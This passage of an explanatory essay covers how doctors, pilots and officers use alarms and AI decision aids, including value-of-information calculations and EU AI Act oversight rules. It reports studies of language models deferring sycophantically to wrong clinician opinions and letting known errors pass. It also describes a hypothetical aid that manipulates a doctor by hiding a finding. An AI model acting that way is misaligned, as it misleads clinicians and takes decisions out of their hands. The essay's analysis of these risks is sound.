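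The alarm can still be a useful reason for a quick check. If a nurse finds a sign that is five times as likely in patients with a clot as in those without, the chance of a clot rises from 16% to about 48%, which would justify calling the doctor. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only 2 of the 884 patients without an alarm have a clot.

People often respond to unreliable alarms less sensibly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in 1995 that the share of alarms most people responded to roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. A doctor who responded to 16% of the alarms at random would find about 3 of the 18 clots the aid had detected. If designers replaced this aid with one that detected only 70% of clots but had a false-alarm rate of 2%, about 42% of its alarms would be true. A doctor who responded to 42% of them at random would find about 6 clots, twice as many as with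 the more sensitive aid.

Sepsis alerts show the problem on a large scale. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delays in treatment can be fatal. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis prediction model from the medical records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold they examined, the model generated alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

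Other systems have had better results. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 sepsis patients at five American hospitals. A machine-learning system called TREWS had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. But staff may have confirmed alerts faster when sepsis was easier to recognise, so the alert may not have caused the whole difference.

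A randomised trial of about 60,000 patients provides stronger evidence. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced electronic sepsis alerts in random order across 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower, in relative terms, with the alerts. The system used a simple rule based on vital signs, not AI. An imperfect alarm can save lives if responding to it is easy and leads to useful treatment, so the share of true alarms isn't enough to decide whether a hospital should use one.

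People under a heavy mental load may not notice an alarm at all. Dehais and colleagues (2014) had 28 pilots land a simulated aircraft in dangerous winds while an alarm warned of a problem with the landing gear. Roughly four in ten failed to notice the alarm. This differs from alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after too many false ones. Cutting false alarms would make people more willing to respond, but it might do little for a pilot or doctor who doesn't notice the alarm.

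Measures meant to make people think can add to their overload. *Who Does What?* refers to research in which cognitive forcing worsened automation bias, and to alert fatigue among physicians. Doctors prompted to reconsider every diagnosis would soon treat the prompt like an alarm that is nearly always false.

### Training

Training takes hours in advance but should take little time during an emergency. The most direct kind lets people experience the machine's mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered failures of the aid during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses than the others did, though still not all of it. More checking should reduce errors of commission, but the experiment had too few participants to show reliably whether it did.

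Warnings are easier to provide than practice, and Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning reduced how much people absorbed an AI's bias into their own judgements. But the results for AI-trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggest that general knowledge of the risk is not always enough. Bahner's participants had to deal with failures themselves, which may be a better way to learn when and how to check.

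Cohen, Freeman and colleagues trained US naval officers to question their own assessments. An officer first builds a story that explains the evidence, such as that an approaching aircraft is hostile, then looks for gaps and conflicts in the story and for the assumptions needed to explain them away. In one exercise, the officer imagines that an infallible crystal ball has shown the assessment to be wrong, and has to explain how that could be. Trained officers identified more conflicting evidence and more alternative explanations. The training helps counter the habit of explaining evidence away, but noticing a conflict in a training problem is easier than abandoning a decision when an aircraft is minutes from the ship.

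The training also teaches officers to stop and question an assessment only if there is time, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unfamiliar or the evidence conflicts. The emergency doctor could apply the same test. If the patient's heart has stopped, she should begin resuscitation at once. If the patient can safely wait two minutes and the ultrasound contradicts the aid's diagnosis, she should work out why before giving a drug that could cause fatal bleeding.

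## What would an AI partner have to do to support sound judgement?

A two-minute check is worth making if it is likely enough to prevent a serious mistake and the delay does little harm. An AI partner, meaning an aid that follows a case and can raise a point without being asked, could apply the same rule and raise contrary evidence whenever the expected benefit outweighed the harm of the delay. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

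### What a check is worth

The emergency doctor is 80% sure that her patient has a clot. Suppose that giving the clot-dissolving drug to a patient without a clot does 300 units of harm, and withholding it from a patient with one does 100. If she gives the drug now, the expected harm is 20% of 300, or 60 units. If she withholds it, the expected harm is 80% of 100, or 80 units. Giving the drug is therefore better, as it is whenever the chance of a clot is above 75%.

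She could first ask for an ultrasound, which comes back clean for 80% of patients without a clot and 10% of patients with one. The table shows what would happen with 100 patients like hers.

| Ultrasound | Patients with a clot | Patients without a clot | Total loss if she treats | Total loss if she withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 16 | 4,800 | 800 |
| Not clean | 72 | 4 | 1,200 | 7,200 |

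She should withhold the drug after a clean result and give it otherwise. The total loss is then 800 + 1,200 = 2,000, or 20 units per patient. Without the ultrasound it was 60, so the ultrasound reduces the loss by 40 units per patient, before counting the delay. If each minute of waiting adds 5 units of loss, she can wait up to eight minutes. If the patient is close to cardiac arrest and each minute adds 25 units, a two-minute ultrasound adds 50, so she should treat at once.

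The value of the check depends on how accurate it is. If the colleague is new to ultrasound, and gets a clean result for 40% of patients without a clot and 20% of patients with one, the check is worth only 8 units. A check is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. For example, a doctor who is more than 96% sure of a clot should still give the drug after a clean result, even from an expert.

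The calculation changes if the result is already in the patient's chart and the doctor has overlooked it. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) works out this case for engineers monitoring the Space Shuttle's engines at NASA's Mission Control. The computer already had all the sensor data, so it only had to select what to display. Horvitz and Barry compare the actions an engineer would choose with and without an extra item on the screen, judge both actions using all the data, and subtract the harm from the delay while the engineer reads the item.

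If the doctor has overlooked a clean ultrasound, the chance of a clot is actually one in three. Giving the drug then has an expected loss of 200 units and withholding it a loss of 33, so pointing out the result reduces the expected loss by about 167 units. Ordering the test reduces it by only about 40 units, because the test has a 24% chance of coming back clean and 24% of 167 is 40. An aid should therefore interrupt much more readily to point out a finding it already has than to suggest another test.

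These values hold only if the doctor uses the information well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight. Horvitz and Barry allow for this by adding a model of how the user will probably respond. If the doctor is as likely as not to dismiss a clean ultrasound and give the drug anyway, the value of ordering the ultrasound falls from 40 units to 20.

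A version of the NASA system went into service in 1993. It ranked possible faults by probability and possible actions by expected benefit, and a later prototype used colour to highlight the most valuable data. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but give no figures on whether decisions improved.

### An independent estimate

An AI partner that has adopted the doctor's view has little to add to it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 difficult published cases to eight language models in 21 configurations. Each model first listed possible diagnoses without help, then saw the same case with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis. The share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's list rose from 66% to 94%.

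When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models also left it out more often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though they could have done so by copying the list.

Some models can therefore form a fairly independent estimate, at least on written cases. Designers can make this easier by having the aid record its estimate before it receives the doctor's, as Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that conform easily. The doctor could also commit to an estimate before seeing the aid's, since people do better in some experiments when they answer before seeing advice. The aid can work while the doctor examines the patient, so producing its estimate takes none of her time.

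If the doctor has already typed her view, she can add that she is not confident in it. When Lopez and colleagues tried this on three models, it restored the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input.

### Finding and ranking contrary evidence

The best demonstration of a system that looks for evidence against its own diagnosis is in Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), where one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. Another chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between the most likely diagnoses.

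The panel was tested on 304 difficult published cases. It received only the findings it requested, and each test added to the cost. With OpenAI's o3 model, the panel was right in 81.9% of cases at an average cost of $4,735, compared with 78.6% at $7,850 for the same model without the panel. The small gain in accuracy and large saving suggest that the panel chose more informative tests.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The model alone started from the hypothesis of a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel started with a question about whether the patient had drunk sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues saw this pattern in several of the cases they read. The panel looked for contrary evidence, while the model alone kept its first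 hypothesis. But their main comparison is between the whole panel and the model alone, so it doesn't show how much the challenger contributed.

The test also measured cost in dollars but left out the delay before results arrive, which could be decisive for a collapsed patient. Every patient was ill, so the test couldn't measure how often the panel would diagnose disease in a healthy person.

Choosing informative tests is only indirect evidence that a model weighs each finding correctly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a more direct check. If a model treats certain findings as multiplying the odds of a hypothesis by eight, then across many such findings, the odds that the hypothesis proves right should be about eight times as high.

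The order of findings can also distort a model's judgement. *CLIMB* (2026) tested models on patients with two conditions at once. When the two were equally severe, GPT-5.6 identified the one whose signs appeared first about twice as often as the other. If a swollen leg is reported before chest pain, an aid might therefore anchor on a clot, as a doctor might.

### Giving sources and being brief

Software can easily record where data came from and how old it is. The Pentagon's targeting platform reportedly displayed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike, but commanders bypassed them. With chat assistants, the greater risk is that the model omits the source when it summarises a long conversation or chart.

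*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared models that had the original material with models that had only an incomplete summary. After a vague hint that something was wrong, models with the original material recovered almost all the right answers in arithmetic and about 80% in logic. Models with only the summary mostly could not correct themselves. An aid should therefore keep the ultrasound report itself, including its time and the name of the person who did the scan.

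To keep a message short, Horvitz and Barry suggest limiting it to the smallest set of findings that leads to the same best action as the full data. For the doctor, this could be one line: "Ultrasound clean at 14:10. Chance of a clot now about 1 in 3." The NASA prototype highlighted single items this way, but chat assistants often don't mention a problem unless someone asks.

In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), eight models that could correct a factual error when it came up by itself let it pass during a routine task in 19% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. If the doctor asks an assistant to write up the order for the drug, she may get a well-written order that doesn't mention the clean ultrasound.

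Brevity can also make a model's judgement worse. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when small models had to reply briefly, those that resisted baseless objections also tended to resist valid corrections. With room to reason, they could resist baseless objections and still accept valid corrections. If there is time, an aid should therefore reason in full but display only its conclusion.

### Holding a position until there is a reason to change it

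An AI partner that gives way whenever a doctor objects can't correct the doctor's mistakes. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models all the findings in 1,035 cases, asked for a diagnosis, and then presented a wrong diagnosis as somebody else's opinion, without adding any new findings. Every model's final accuracy was lower when the opinion was attributed to experienced clinicians than when it was attributed to neighbours with no medical training, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points.

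Some deference to clinicians is reasonable. The models averaged only 57% accuracy without answer options, so an experienced clinician who disagreed with one would often be right. But the clinicians in this experiment were always wrong, so all deference looks like a mistake. Fang and colleagues also described panels of five clinicians who disagreed, and the models became more accurate as more of the five backed the right diagnosis. The models apparently used the opinions as evidence, but many gave a clinician's opinion too much weight against a complete set of findings.

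A useful AI partner has to yield to a doctor more often when she is right than when she is wrong. Lopez and colleagues measured how often models yielded in each case by having a simulated clinician argue with them.

| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 with no extended reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
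| GPT-5 with the most reasoning | 26% | 6% | 4.2 |

The ratio in the last column works roughly like a likelihood ratio, although the two rates come from different cases. A doctor who persuades GPT-4o learns nothing about whether she is right, while persuading GPT-5 after it has reasoned at length is fair evidence that she is. But this version of GPT-5 also rejected about three quarters of valid corrections, so failing to persuade it is only weak evidence that she is wrong.

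The balance also varies with the task. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) compared how ten models responded to suggestions on other questions and found that GPT-4o was the best at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. A hospital would have to test an aid on the kinds of cases the hospital handles.

Developers may find it hard to make models resist unsupported pressure without also making them less willing to accept real evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for increasing resistance often had this side effect, partly because both behaviours rely on some of the same parts of the network. *Room to Reconsider* attributes some of this conflict to tests that cut models off before they finish reasoning. It tested only small models and challenged them only with an objection that contained no information, so it is unclear whether its finding applies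 to the systems a hospital would buy.

### Naming what would change the decision, and buying time

Before the ultrasound, an aid could tell the doctor that a clean result should lead her to withhold the drug. If she agrees then, she may find it harder to blame a clean result on poor images later. The aid can easily calculate this once it has the probabilities and losses, but recognising when another finding is needed is harder, since language models tend to answer even when the evidence is insufficient.

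Models can learn to estimate more accurately how likely they are to be right. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained four models to make this estimate from the evidence they had so far. The training cut the error in these estimates, measured by the Brier score, by up to 60%. The models' confidence came to depend on which findings were present as well as how many. The tests covered clinical diagnosis but did not involve live patients.

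An aid could also look for reversible actions that make waiting safer. While a colleague does the ultrasound, the team could support the patient's blood pressure and prepare the clot-dissolving drug without giving it. If this reduces the harm of waiting from 25 units a minute to 5, the two-minute delay for the ultrasound does 10 units of harm instead of 50, and the scan is now worth doing. The experiments by Fang, Lopez, Nori and their colleagues don't measure whether a model can find such actions. The NASA system came closer, because it ranked actions by their expected benefit over time and engineers could keep a manoeuvre going by redirecting fuel to another engine.

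### Advice that ends the search

An AI partner will sometimes be wrong, and a hospital could easily overestimate how often it is right by relying on multiple-choice tests. The models in Fang and colleagues' study averaged 77% when they chose from a list of diagnoses that included the correct one, but 20 points less when they had to name a diagnosis themselves, as an emergency doctor has to.

Even accurate advice can make the final decision worse if it stops people from checking further. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves this for an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule but must spend effort to gather information. Advice that takes no effort to get can make this reasoner's final decisions worse on average when there are three or more possibilities, but never when there are only two, such as clot or no clot.

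In one of their examples, a doctor sees three kinds of patient. Treatment greatly helps those with severe disease, slightly helps those at low risk, and harms those with a condition that makes it dangerous. Without advice, the doctor would order a test before deciding. The advice can leave her sure enough to skip the test, even though the test would have been worth more to the patient than the advice was. Skipping it is sensible given the effort it would take her, but the patient bears the result.

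Chen and colleagues also show that as advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they get better. A hospital therefore can't assume that a more accurate aid will improve care, and has to monitor whether doctors order fewer useful tests after they start using it. In the emergency, where the diagnosis could be a clot, a heart attack or a collapsed lung, an aid that suggests a clot should also name the test most likely to overturn that diagnosis.

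### Persuasion, stress and interruptions

An aid that can predict how the doctor will respond is more useful, but it can also manipulate her. Suppose the aid's estimates favour withholding the drug, and it predicts that she will give too much weight to a swollen leg. The display most likely to make her withhold the drug would leave out the swollen leg. Everything on her screen would be true, but the aid would in effect have made the decision. If its estimates were wrong, she would have no way to find out.

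One protection is to let people call up any data they want, as NASA's engineers could. A hospital could also require the aid to show the strongest finding on each side, regardless of what its model of the doctor predicts.

The losses in the calculation are value judgements too. If wrongly giving the drug did 100 units of harm instead of 300, the ultrasound would be worth 8 units instead of 40, and the aid would interrupt far less often. Whoever sets those figures makes part of the decision for every patient. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, describe the same danger in military systems, where political and ethical choices can end up inside software that commanders can't inspect.

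The number of patients waiting and the time left to act are more informative inputs for an AI aid than the doctor's stress, and measuring them requires no sensors on the doctor. Experiments have not found that stress consistently makes people rely on AI too much or too little, so even a perfect reading of stress from voice or heart rate would not show which error to correct. EU law also places emotion-recognition systems in one of its high-risk categories, though it is not obvious that a stress sensor would count as one.

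Interruptions do harm beyond the delay. The model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a penalty for the interruption itself, separate from the time a person spends answering, so a question still carries a penalty if the system withdraws it before anyone replies. Needless objections, like false alarms, also make later ones less useful. If they halve the chance that the doctor acts on a clean ultrasound, they halve the ultrasound's value. An aid should therefore speak only when the expected benefit is somewhat greater than the harm from the immediate delay.

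### Human checks when only seconds remain

If a decision must be made in a few seconds, there may be no time for any of this. Many people still regard human approval as an essential safeguard. Keating notes that the US and China jointly stated in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that military procedures should require human verification of lethal actions and that independent boards should investigate every failure involving AI.

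Critics reply that such approval can be a formality. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a panacea. Mackiewicz's own examples partly support the critics. He attributes a 2021 US strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians to operators who relied on faulty automated cues, so people were already in a position to check them.

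Whether a hurried check helps depends on how well people can tell good recommendations from bad ones in the time they have. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, 50 of them wrong, and an officer has four seconds to check each one. If she blocks 10% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the right ones, she stops 5 wrongful shots and 19 justified ones. The check does more good than harm only if a wrongful shot is more than 3.8 times as bad as blocking a justified one. That is easy to accept for a planned strike near a school, but not for a ship with a missile approaching. If she had time to consult separate evidence and blocked 60% of the wrong recommendations, but still only 2% of the right ones, she would stop 30 wrongful shots, and the check would be worthwhile even if both mistakes were equally bad.

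Slowing the decision is often better, but only when people have chosen the deadline, as the US military did when it decided to strike 1,000 targets in Iran in one day. The crew at Überlingen had 36 seconds and couldn't slow the decision. Mackiewicz warns that AI could speed up a crisis and leave fewer opportunities to defuse it, which is a reason to build in pauses even when the software could run without them.

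When nobody can slow a decision, people can agree on the rules beforehand, while they have time to debate them. Mackiewicz calls for procedures that specify how commanders may use AI. The Überlingen crew might have survived if their manuals had clearly stated that the collision-avoidance system takes priority over the controller. But rules cover only what their writers foresaw and depend on current information. The Minab school, for example, was on a target list that people had prepared in advance.

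Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers who habitually defer to AI will lose the ability to quickly judge unfamiliar situations that no rule covers. They want military academies to have officers write down their reasoning for later audit, practise challenging decisions, and keep a way to work without AI. Their argument draws on the military theorist Clausewitz, and experiments would be needed to show whether officers' judgement declines. They also cite research in which people accepted 60% to 80% of automated recommendations even when these were wrong, but that rate depends heavily on the task and the design.

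### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's current text, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

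The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emotion recognition, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The later date would normally apply to an aid regulated as a medical device, such as the one for detecting clots. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover air defence or targeting.

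Article 14 requires separate checks by two people only for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces, and national or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border control. For other high-risk systems, one overseer who looks only at the system's output could be enough to comply, although such a check can't catch an error in the underlying data. The right to override also does little to help someone who has four seconds to decide and no other source of information.

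*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, because a system's design and the conditions in which people use it also cause automation bias. It adds that authorities will find the awareness requirement hard to enforce. A regulator can't tell from a training manual whether a doctor was aware of the risk when she accepted the system's advice. The regulator would learn more from a simulation in which doctors had to catch planted errors in the time they would have with a real patient.
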